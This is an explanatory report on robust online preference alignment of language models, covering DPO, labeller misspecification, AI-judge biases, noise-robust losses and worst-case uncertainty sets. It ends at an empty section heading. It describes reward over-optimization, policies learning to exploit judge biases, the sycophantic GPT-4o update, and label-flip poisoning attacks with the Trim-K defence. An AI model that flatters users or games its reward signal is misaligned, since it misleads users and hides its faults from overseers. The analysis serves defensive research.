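# Robust online alignment of language models when the preference labeller is wrong: worst-case objectives and sensitivity penalties

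## Training a language model on pairwise preferences

Preference training comes after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, developers adjust a language model using judgements that one response is better than another. These judgements come from people, other language models, and reward models, which are networks that give each response a score. In online training, the model being trained generates the responses to be compared, and new ones are sampled as training goes on. Robust online alignment is the study of how to train in this way when the judgements differ systematically from what the developers intended.

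A *policy*, written π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model that preference training starts from and keeps the policy close to. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, so many papers write it as π_SFT. The *preference oracle* is the source of judgements about which of two responses is better, such as a pool of annotators, a reward model or an AI judge. It is defined by P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that it prefers y₁ to y₂ as a response to prompt x, and the probabilities of the two verdicts sum to one.

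In this literature, "oracle" also has a meaning from optimization theory, where it is a routine that returns a gradient or a noisy estimate of one. "Oracle complexity" is the number of such estimates an algorithm requires. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) uses both senses. Its oracle uncertainty set is a set of possible labellers, and its oracle complexity is a count of gradient samples.

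### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison records only a winner. To get from winners to a scale of quality, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and the chance that one response beats another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

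If one response's reward is 0.85 higher than the other's, the probability that it is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 0.70. The probability is 0.50 if the rewards are equal and about 0.30 if its reward is 0.85 lower. It depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

The model restricts which preferences it can represent. If A beats B with probability 0.70 and B beats C with probability 0.70, the two reward gaps add up to 1.7, so A must beat C with probability 0.85. The model cannot fit a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, count the assumption that one reward function can represent diverse human preferences among the main weaknesses of current practice.

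Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older and more complex form of preference training, has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l the one it rejected. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

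### Reward with a leash

Training on the reward alone would push the policy towards whatever response scores highest, however strange. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses produced by the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The constant β > 0 sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing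 onto a few high-scoring answers.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into the task of minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm and normalizing gives KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x) for each prompt. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*.

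A small β can turn a labeller's mild preference into near-certainty in the model. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of one half each, and the first has the higher reward by 0.85. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the first response 70% of the time, just as often as the labeller would. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 85%, and with β = 0.1, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues, it reaches 99.98%.

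Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the *reward–policy equivalence*:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward function thus has an optimal policy, and that policy determines the reward up to an additive constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so the constant cancels and the policy keeps all the information about the reward that comparisons could provide.

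### Direct preference optimization and the log-ratio score

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this equivalence to do without a separate reward model. Its central quantity is the *log-ratio score*,

$$h_\pi(x,y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the first response than of the second, relative to the reference policy. Substituting the equivalence into the Bradley–Terry model cancels Z(x) and leaves σ(βh) as the preference probability that the policy implies. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

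$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every score is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of one response and halves that of another. The score becomes 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the implied preference for the first response is 0.53. The loss on that pair is 0.63 if the labeller picks the first response and 0.76 if the labeller picks the second. If the labeller picks the first response 70% of the time, the score must reach 8.47 for the implied preference to match that rate, so the odds of the first response against the second must grow by a factor of about 4,800.

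The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, each pair is weighted by σ(−βh), which is largest where the policy's current ranking disagrees with the labeller's. These pairs get the most weight whether the policy or the labeller is right.

The equivalence is exact only if the policy class can represent every possible distribution over responses, which would take far more parameters than a neural network has. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The paper's counterexample has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter that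 can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second. If comparisons of the first response with the third dominate the data, DPO favours the first response over the second, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. This happens even with unlimited data and flawless labels. "Misspecified" in the title means that the network can't express the true reward. In work on robust alignment, misspecification usually means a fault in the labeller, and a real training run can have both problems.

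### Offline and online training

In offline training, all the comparisons are collected before training begins. In the original DPO procedure, developers either sample pairs from the reference policy and have them labelled, or reuse a public dataset. Online training repeats a cycle of sampling pairs from the current policy (*on-policy sampling*), querying the preference oracle, and updating the policy. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimization between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning, because it keeps pairwise supervision but applies it to the current policy's outputs.

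*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats offline and online training as the ends of a range, defined by how many updates pass between refreshes of the response generator. Fully online training refreshes it after every update, and offline training never does. The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model as the labeller. On the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge and win rates corrected for response length, the starting model scored 27.3%, offline DPO 53.2% and online DPO 83.1%. Refreshing every ten updates gave 81.6%, so most of the gain of online over offline training does not require a refresh after every update. On mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, accuracy on the Math500 test set rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline training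 and 58.7% with online training.

An earlier comparison at Google DeepMind, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found a clear advantage for online methods. In its experiments, the coverage or quality of the offline data alone could not explain the gap. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account in which coverage, the degree to which the sampled responses carry information about the target policy, matters because it changes during training. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to the target, and samples from the improved policy are more informative than the previous ones. If a learner can use only samples from the initial policy, the number of samples it needs because of poor coverage grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed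 error. For on-policy DPO, that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

The proof assumes that the preference oracle is exact. Kim and colleagues remark that if it is not, the learned preferences converge to those of the oracle. Online training then converges quickly to the wrong preferences.

Online training does not always beat offline training, and the quality of the labeller on the policy's own, shifting output is probably part of the reason. In the instruction-following runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. To counter this, they used a length-corrected reward to choose among saved versions of the model. In *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, offline DPO climbed to roughly 0.6 above the baseline by step 200 and stayed there, while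 online DPO with the same external reward model never moved more than 0.2 from the baseline. The paper attributes the failure to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to produce features that the reward model over-weights. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it from other differences between the two runs.

Moving from offline to online training also complicates the mathematics, because the policy then affects which pairs are generated as well as the loss on each pair. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) includes the policy's effect on which pairs are generated in the training objective.

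### The available labeller and the intended one

The *nominal oracle* is the preference oracle that developers have in training. The *ideal oracle* consists of the preference probabilities that they intend the model to learn, which nobody observes. Li and colleagues write the nominal oracle as P* and the ideal one as P^id. This notation can confuse readers who move between papers, since Rafailov and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both use the star for the true preferences.

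Single labels vary by chance even when the oracle is perfect. If the right probability of preferring one response is 0.70, about three labels in ten will go to the other, but this variation averages out as labels accumulate. *Misspecification* is a systematic difference between the nominal and the ideal oracle, which collecting more labels does not remove. Suppose the ideal probability of preferring the first response is 0.45, but the nominal oracle slightly favours confident prose and chooses that response with probability 0.55. After 100 independent labels, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.05, so the developers could not be sure which response is better. After 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.005, and they would be confident, wrongly, that the first response is better.

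The KL-regularized solution magnifies the difference. When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first response 12% of the time under the ideal oracle and 88% of the time under the nominal oracle, even though the nominal oracle's preference probability is off by only 0.10.

### Training against the worst labeller

Developers who cannot observe the ideal oracle may still be willing to say how far from it the nominal one could be. Worst-case training puts that judgement to use. They state a set of labellers that they consider possible, imagine an adversary who picks from the set the labeller most damaging to a given policy, and choose the policy whose loss is smallest under that treatment. With L_P(π) for the loss of policy π under labeller P, and U for the set, the problem is

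$$\min_\pi \; \max_{P\in U} \; L_P(\pi).$$

Suppose one policy has a loss of 0.60 under the nominal oracle and 0.80 under the worst labeller in the set, while a second has losses of 0.65 and 0.70. Ordinary training selects the first policy and worst-case training selects the second. The second policy's loss is 0.05 higher if the nominal oracle is right, but 0.10 lower in the worst case. Worst-case training makes this choice without estimating how probable each labeller is.

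The general theory is distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They describe it as a middle way between stochastic programming and classical robust optimization. Stochastic programming minimizes expected loss under one distribution, which the planner must know exactly. Classical robust optimization ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make it too cautious for practical use. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes expected loss under the worst distribution in an *uncertainty set*, which Kuhn and colleagues call an ambiguity set. Many such sets contain all distributions within a given distance, the *radius*, of a reference distribution.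 At radius zero, the set contains only the reference distribution, and the problem reduces to minimizing expected loss under it.

Methods differ in what they let the adversary change. Sahu and Wells let the distribution of the preference data shift, because the people who use a model may differ from those who labelled its training data. Li and colleagues leave the sampling to the policy and let the adversary change each preference probability by up to a fixed amount. In both cases the guarantee covers only the set of alternatives the adversary can choose from. If the ideal oracle lies outside that set, the worst-case loss does not bound the policy's loss under that oracle. Making the set very large sacrifices performance under realistic labellers to guard against ones that nobody would employ.

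## How preference labellers err, and how the errors are modelled

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and how often depends on what they are asked to judge. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, two human judges agreed on 81–82% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with humans on 80–85%, according to figures quoted by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Persuasiveness is harder to agree on. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). By contrast, the scores that nine people gave model responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.

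Labellers can disagree often without anyone being mistaken. If two people choose independently, and each prefers the first response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all comparisons are equally lopsided, an ideal oracle could therefore produce agreement of 56% (with p = 0.67) or 81% (with p = 0.89).

High agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because labellers can share a mistake. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, people and language models labelled the same 300 pairs of responses. Agreement between people and models was around 80%, with a maximum of 90.33%. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among people. This higher rate could reflect more careful labelling or shared preferences.

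Published noise rates are similarly ambiguous, because a single percentage does not separate chance variation from misspecification. For example, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, above 25%.

### Biases of AI judges

Researchers can isolate misspecification by changing something that should not affect the labeller's verdict and checking whether it does. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test on seven language-model judges from 2024 and 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They swapped the order of the responses, padded one of them, added a fake citation, rewrote one in an emotional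 tone, or inserted a sentence claiming that most people preferred it.

A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtracted that effect. Their measure, the *excess*, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated minus the share that stay the same after the tested change. A judge that keeps 96% of its verdicts on repetition and 85% after the change has an excess of 11 percentage points. They called a judge biased in a test only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its excess was above 5 points.

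By this standard, every typed decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and some in as many as eight. Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight models changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, but the language-model judges of 2026 rarely did. Those judges were less biased overall, although the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of judge. Good calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the judge is right, did not protect against bias.

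Whether a change in verdict is an error depends on the ideal oracle. The benchmark treats tone as irrelevant, but developers might reasonably want a model not to answer an arithmetic question angrily. The change is more clearly an error when the cue is a false claim about what most people prefer.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every response from 0 to 10, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They counted how often each model chose its own response from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include its responses. Across 20 models, more capable models often showed more self-preference. Asking the judge to compare the responses on one dimension at a time reduced the bias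 by 31.5% on average. The method relies on the two scoring models to decide which responses are equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. On deliberately difficult cases, their classification of pairs as equal or unequal matched that of human experts 79.8% of the time.

Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own output, probably does less harm in online training than in leaderboards. Both responses in an on-policy comparison come from the policy, so the bias doesn't directly favour either. The judge can still favour the response closer to its own style, and training would then pull the policy towards that style.

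Position bias is easier to deal with, because developers can randomize the order of the responses. If a judge prefers response A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, randomizing the order makes the judge act as an oracle that prefers A with probability 0.7. Randomizing doesn't correct biases about length or tone, which are properties of the response itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts judge biases into 12 types and warns that a model trained against a biased judge may learn to exploit the biases instead of writing better responses.

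### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

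Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well. After two days of monitoring the released model, OpenAI could see that it was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and, starting on the Monday, restored the earlier version over roughly 24 hours.

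In this report's terms, the thumbs ratings were part of the nominal oracle, and users' approval in the A/B tests had much the same bias. A validation set labelled by the faulty oracle cannot expose the fault. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This describes misspecification, because more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

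The episode is weaker evidence about how much each cause contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, combined several changes in the update, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Thumbs ratings apply to single responses, so training on them was not strictly pairwise preference training.

### Over-optimizing a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same danger under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label comparisons, then trained "proxy" reward models on those labels. When they optimized responses against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, even while the proxy score kept rising. When they sampled n responses and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gain in gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root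 of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

Although direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO and two related methods also deteriorate as the policy moves further from its starting point, often before the first pass through the data is complete. The stalled online DPO runs in *CroCo* may be another example.

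A calculation with three responses shows how a small fault can have this effect. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.50, a good one with probability 0.49 and a flattering one with probability 0.01. Their ideal rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The nominal rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the labeller is wrong only about the flattering answer. The exact solution of the KL-regularized problem gives these results:

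| Policy | Probability of flattering answer | Average nominal reward | Average ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.51 | −0.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.998 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

With a mild KL penalty, the policy chooses the flattering answer most of the time, and this cannot be detected from the nominal reward. An auditor who checked the labeller on the reference policy's output would see the flattering answer once in a hundred responses.

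### Random flips at a known rate

The simplest error model starts with a correct label and reverses it with a fixed probability e, whatever the prompt and responses. If the ideal probability of preferring the first response is p, the observed probability is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). Flips therefore pull every preference towards an even split, but they never reverse a majority if e is below one half. With e = 0.2, a preference of 0.70 becomes 0.62 and one of 0.55 becomes 0.53.

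Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the shrinkage by changing the loss. Let L₊ be the DPO loss on a pair when the label is correct, and L₋ the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. They look for weights a and b such that a times the loss on the observed label, plus b times the loss on the opposite label, equals L₊ on average. The observed label is correct with probability 1 − e, so the average is

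$$\big[(1-e)a + eb\big]\,L_+ + \big[ea + (1-e)b\big]\,L_-.$$

The first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives the *debiased loss*:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{observed label}) - e\,L(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}.$$

For the earlier pair, the loss is 0.63 if the labeller picks the first response and 0.76 otherwise. If the first response is the right choice and e = 0.2, the debiased loss is 0.58 when the observed label is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.63, which is the loss under the correct label. The ordinary loss averages 0.65.

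The correction also changes which preference the policy learns. If the policy can fit any preference, ordinary DPO fits the observed probability q, while the debiased loss fits (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which undoes the flips exactly. With p = 0.70 and e = 0.2, DPO learns 0.62 and the debiased loss recovers 0.70. An older remedy, conservative DPO, gives the observed label weight 1 − e and the opposite label weight e, which shrinks the preference further, from 0.62 to 0.57.

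Debiasing the loss increases its variance. For log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to a normalizing term, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the shortfall in reward by a multiple of √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of comparisons and e the flip rate. The bound requires the reference policy to cover the relevant responses well. Matching the bound for flip-free labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF, the debiased loss performed better than DPO and conservative DPO when the researchers added flips. The theory assumes that e is known, but in practice they tuned it by cross-validation.

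Overestimating e can be harmful. If the observed probability is 0.15 and developers assume e = 0.2, the corrected probability is −0.08. No policy can fit a negative probability, and the average debiased loss falls without limit as the policy favours the second response more strongly.

Random flips do limited damage even without a correction. Im and Li analysed a broad family of preference losses after a finite number of training steps, in a setting where the prompts form two clusters with opposite right answers. If the clusters are well separated, the error in ranking new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate is within a small distance of one half. That distance shrinks roughly as √(log N/N) as the number of comparisons N grows. Poorly separated data need many more samples. Real preference data are more complicated than two clusters, but the result is consistent with the algebra,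 since random flips at a rate below one half don't change which answer the majority prefers.

Systematic bias can reverse the majority preference. Suppose the ideal probability of choosing the first response is p = 0.55, but the labeller dislikes something about that response and chooses it with probability 0.45, a bias of −0.10. Random flips at a rate below one half could not cause this reversal. If developers apply the debiased loss with an assumed flip rate e, the learned preference is ½ − 0.05/(1 − 2e), which is 0.44 for e = 0.1, 0.42 for e = 0.2 and 0.25 for e = 0.4. The correction assumes that the observed majority is right and strengthens it, so it moves the policy further from the ideal value than ordinary DPO would.

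### Flip rates that depend on the comparison

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the flip rate vary by giving each comparison its own flip probability. It estimates this probability by logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, their perplexity under the model and the gap between their implied rewards. Training alternates between this flip model and the policy. A comparison with an estimated flip probability of one half has no influence on the policy. Above one half, its influence reverses, so the method can in principle correct a label that is more likely wrong than right. The paper cites as motivation a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) that ten percentage points more flips can cut alignment performance, measured by win rate, by 30%.

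This model can represent some systematic errors, but not all. Solving the flip equation for the rate gives e = (p − q)/(2p − 1). Turning a preference of 0.55 into 0.45 requires a flip probability of 1, so the labeller must reverse the right verdict every time. No flip rate can change an even split, so the model cannot represent a labeller who breaks ties in favour of the longer answer. Flips also cannot exaggerate a preference from 0.70 to 0.90.

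The choice of features also restricts the model. Xu and colleagues use averages and absolute differences, which stay the same when the two responses are swapped. A labeller who favours long responses tends to err when the better response is shorter, but not when it is longer. The model cannot distinguish these two cases because its features do not show which response is longer. Identification is also a problem, because only q can be estimated from the data and many combinations of p and e give the same q. Choosing the right combination depends on the logistic form, so the paper's consistency result assumes an accurate estimate of the flip model.

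### A bound on every preference probability

Li and colleagues do not try to describe how errors arise. They assume only that no preference probability is off by more than a radius ρ. Writing z = (x, y₁, y₂) for a comparison and p₀(z) for the probability at the centre of the set, they admit every preference oracle that satisfies

$$|p(z) - p_0(z)| \le \rho \quad \text{for every } z.$$

With ρ = 0.10, a central probability of 0.45 could stand for any probability from 0.35 to 0.55. This range includes the reversal from 0.55 to 0.45 on which the debiased loss failed. Within the radius, errors on different comparisons can point in different directions, and the resulting preferences need not fit the Bradley–Terry model or even be transitive. If the central oracle is indifferent between A, B and C, a radius of 0.05 allows a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.55.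 The only structural requirement is that an error that raises the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ must lower the probability of preferring y₂ to y₁ by the same amount. Position bias violates this requirement unless developers randomize the order of the responses.

Li and colleagues call this a Wasserstein set. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance by which probability must move to turn one into the other. A label is either 0 or 1, so changing a labeller's probability of answering 1 from 0.70 to 0.62 moves probability of 0.08 a distance of one, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.08. In general, the distance between labellers who answer 1 with probabilities p and q is |p − q|. To show that it is no larger, suppose a single random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, determines both labels, with the first equal to 1 when U < p and the second equal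 to 1 when U < q. The labels then differ with probability |p − q|. The distance is also no smaller, because however the two labels are paired, the average gap between them is at least the gap between their averages, |p − q|. For binary labels, a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is therefore an interval of half-width ρ around the central probability. It applies to each comparison separately, unlike the balls around whole data distributions in several other robust methods.

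Li and colleagues also impose a *margin condition*, which requires every central probability to lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ, for some positive δ, and the radius to be smaller than δ. This keeps both ends of every interval between 0 and 1. Without the condition, a central probability of 0.97 and a radius of 0.05 would allow a probability of 1.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition limits the gap between the rewards of any two responses to log((1 − δ)/δ), which is 2.9 for δ = 0.05 and 2.2 for δ = 0.10.

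This requirement is strict because it applies to every possible comparison. If the labeller is 97% sure about even one pair, the radius must be below 0.03 everywhere. Many AI judges give the same verdict nearly every time they see a given pair, so their preference probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the radius must be close to zero. Developers could cut the intervals off at 0 and 1, but this departs from the assumptions of the theory. They could also use a judge's stated probabilities instead of its verdicts, but this works only if those probabilities are meaningful.

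The pointwise set also contains random label flips at moderate rates. Flipping labels at rate e changes a preference probability p by e|1 − 2p|, which is less than e. A set of radius 0.10 therefore covers flips at a rate of 10%. Flips at a rate of 25% would change a probability of 0.90 to 0.70, which is outside the set.

### A limited number of flips

An attacker who tampers with a dataset may reverse a few labels and leave the rest unchanged. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) model an attacker who chooses at most K of N comparisons and reverses their labels. The defender knows an upper limit on K but not which labels changed, and has no clean data to check against.

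Their defence relies on a property of log-linear policies. Each response has a vector of features, and v is the difference between the two vectors in a pair. Reversing the label changes that pair's contribution to the DPO gradient by exactly βv, whatever the current parameters. The defender can therefore calculate before training how much damage a flip of each pair could do. Trim-K, the simpler method, deletes the K pairs with the largest potential damage and trains on the remainder. The attacker may still have flipped K of the remaining pairs, but together they can shift the average gradient by no more than

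$$\frac{K}{N-K}\; s_{K+1},$$

where s₍K+1₎ is the largest potential damage, β‖v‖, among the pairs that remain. A second term accounts for the useful data that the defender threw away. If training stays within a bounded region where the loss has enough curvature, the bound on the gradient becomes a bound on how far the final policy can drift from the one that clean labels would have produced.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested Trim-K on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and flipped 30% of them, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean data. When the attack flipped the highest-impact pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. Those are the pairs that Trim-K deletes, so this attack is the most favourable case for it. Under an attack that steered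 the policy towards a chosen target, Trim-K with an added quadratic penalty reached 0.118, against 0.130 for DPO with the same penalty. When fewer labels were flipped, trimming and regularization sometimes did more damage than the attack.

A budget limits how many labels are wrong, while the pointwise set limits how wrong each preference probability can be. With ρ = 0.10 and 160,000 comparisons, an adversary confined to the pointwise set can change about 16,000 labels on average, but can change no single label with probability above 0.10. An adversary with a budget of 16,000 flips can use them all on one topic and reverse every label there. Some biases of AI judges resemble the second case more closely, since they reverse a few labels and leave most unchanged. A fixed budget of labels does not carry over directly to online training, where new comparisons keep arriving. Theories of online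 learning use a cumulative error budget instead.

### The centre of the set

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper centres the pointwise set on the true oracle. The later version centres it on the nominal oracle, which supplies the training labels. Distance between oracles is symmetric, so the true oracle lies within ρ of the nominal one exactly when the nominal one lies within ρ of the true one. The two training problems still differ, because the worst-case objective starts from the average loss at the central oracle. Developers can estimate that loss only if they can query that oracle, and nobody can query the true one. If they use the available labels in the first version's formula, they are solving the later version's problem.

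Centring the set on the nominal oracle rather than the true one also changes the guarantee. The worst-case loss then covers every ideal compatible with the labeller that developers hired, which is what they need, rather than every faulty labeller they might have hired. Suppose the nominal probability is 0.45 and the radius is 0.10. If the ideal probability is 0.55, it lies at the edge of the set, and the worst-case loss on that comparison is at least as large as the loss under the ideal oracle. If the ideal probability is 0.60, it lies outside the set. Li and colleagues warn that a set that is too narrow or "miscentered" can preserve or amplify undesirable preferences.

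An interval around the nominal probability also treats errors in both directions alike. In the example, it includes both 0.35 and 0.55. Developers often know which way a labeller leans, for instance towards long answers. They can use that knowledge by moving the centre of the interval, as a length-corrected reward does, whereas enlarging the radius makes training more cautious about everything without accounting for the direction of the bias.

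### Whether a radius of 0.05 to 0.10 is realistic

Li and colleagues use radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10 in their experiments. These radii measure something different from the 5-point threshold of Lukassen and colleagues, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. For example, one judge's preference probabilities might all be off by 0.05, while another judge is exactly right on 95% of comparisons but gives a probability of 0.05 instead of the ideal 0.95 on the rest. Their average errors are almost the same, at 0.050 and 0.045, but the second judge would need a radius of 0.90 rather than 0.05, because the radius has to cover the largest error.

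Several measured biases are probably compatible with a small radius. The order of the answers hardly affects the 2026 language-model judges, and randomizing it corrects much of the remaining bias. Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of their tests mainly overturned low-confidence verdicts of the typed decision models. A shift of 0.10 can reverse such a verdict by moving a probability from 0.55 to 0.45. The fall in accuracy from 99% to 42% under emotional rewriting is harder to reconcile with a small radius. At least 57% of the verdicts must have changed from right to wrong, and wherever the ideal probability for the better answer is 0.90 or more, a wrong verdict implies an error of at least 0.40.

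Raising the radius cannot accommodate errors of that size, because the margin condition requires the radius to be smaller than the nominal probability. The top of the interval is therefore always less than twice that probability. If the nominal probability is 0.30, no permitted radius gives an interval that includes an ideal probability of 0.60, let alone 0.90. A radius of 0.05 to 0.10 makes most sense for the diffuse error that remains after developers have found and corrected the large biases.

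A radius estimated from labels on the reference policy's responses can be too small for the trained policy, as the example of the flattering answer shows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller in that example is exactly right when comparing the ordinary answer with the good one, but the nominal probability is off by 0.61 in any comparison between the flattering answer and one of the others. Such comparisons are rare among pairs drawn from the reference policy, so the average error on those pairs is only 0.012. With the same labeller, the average error is 0.31 on pairs drawn from the policy trained with β = 0.25, because training has moved the policy to the responses that the labeller misjudges.

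## The online objective: training on comparisons the model generates itself

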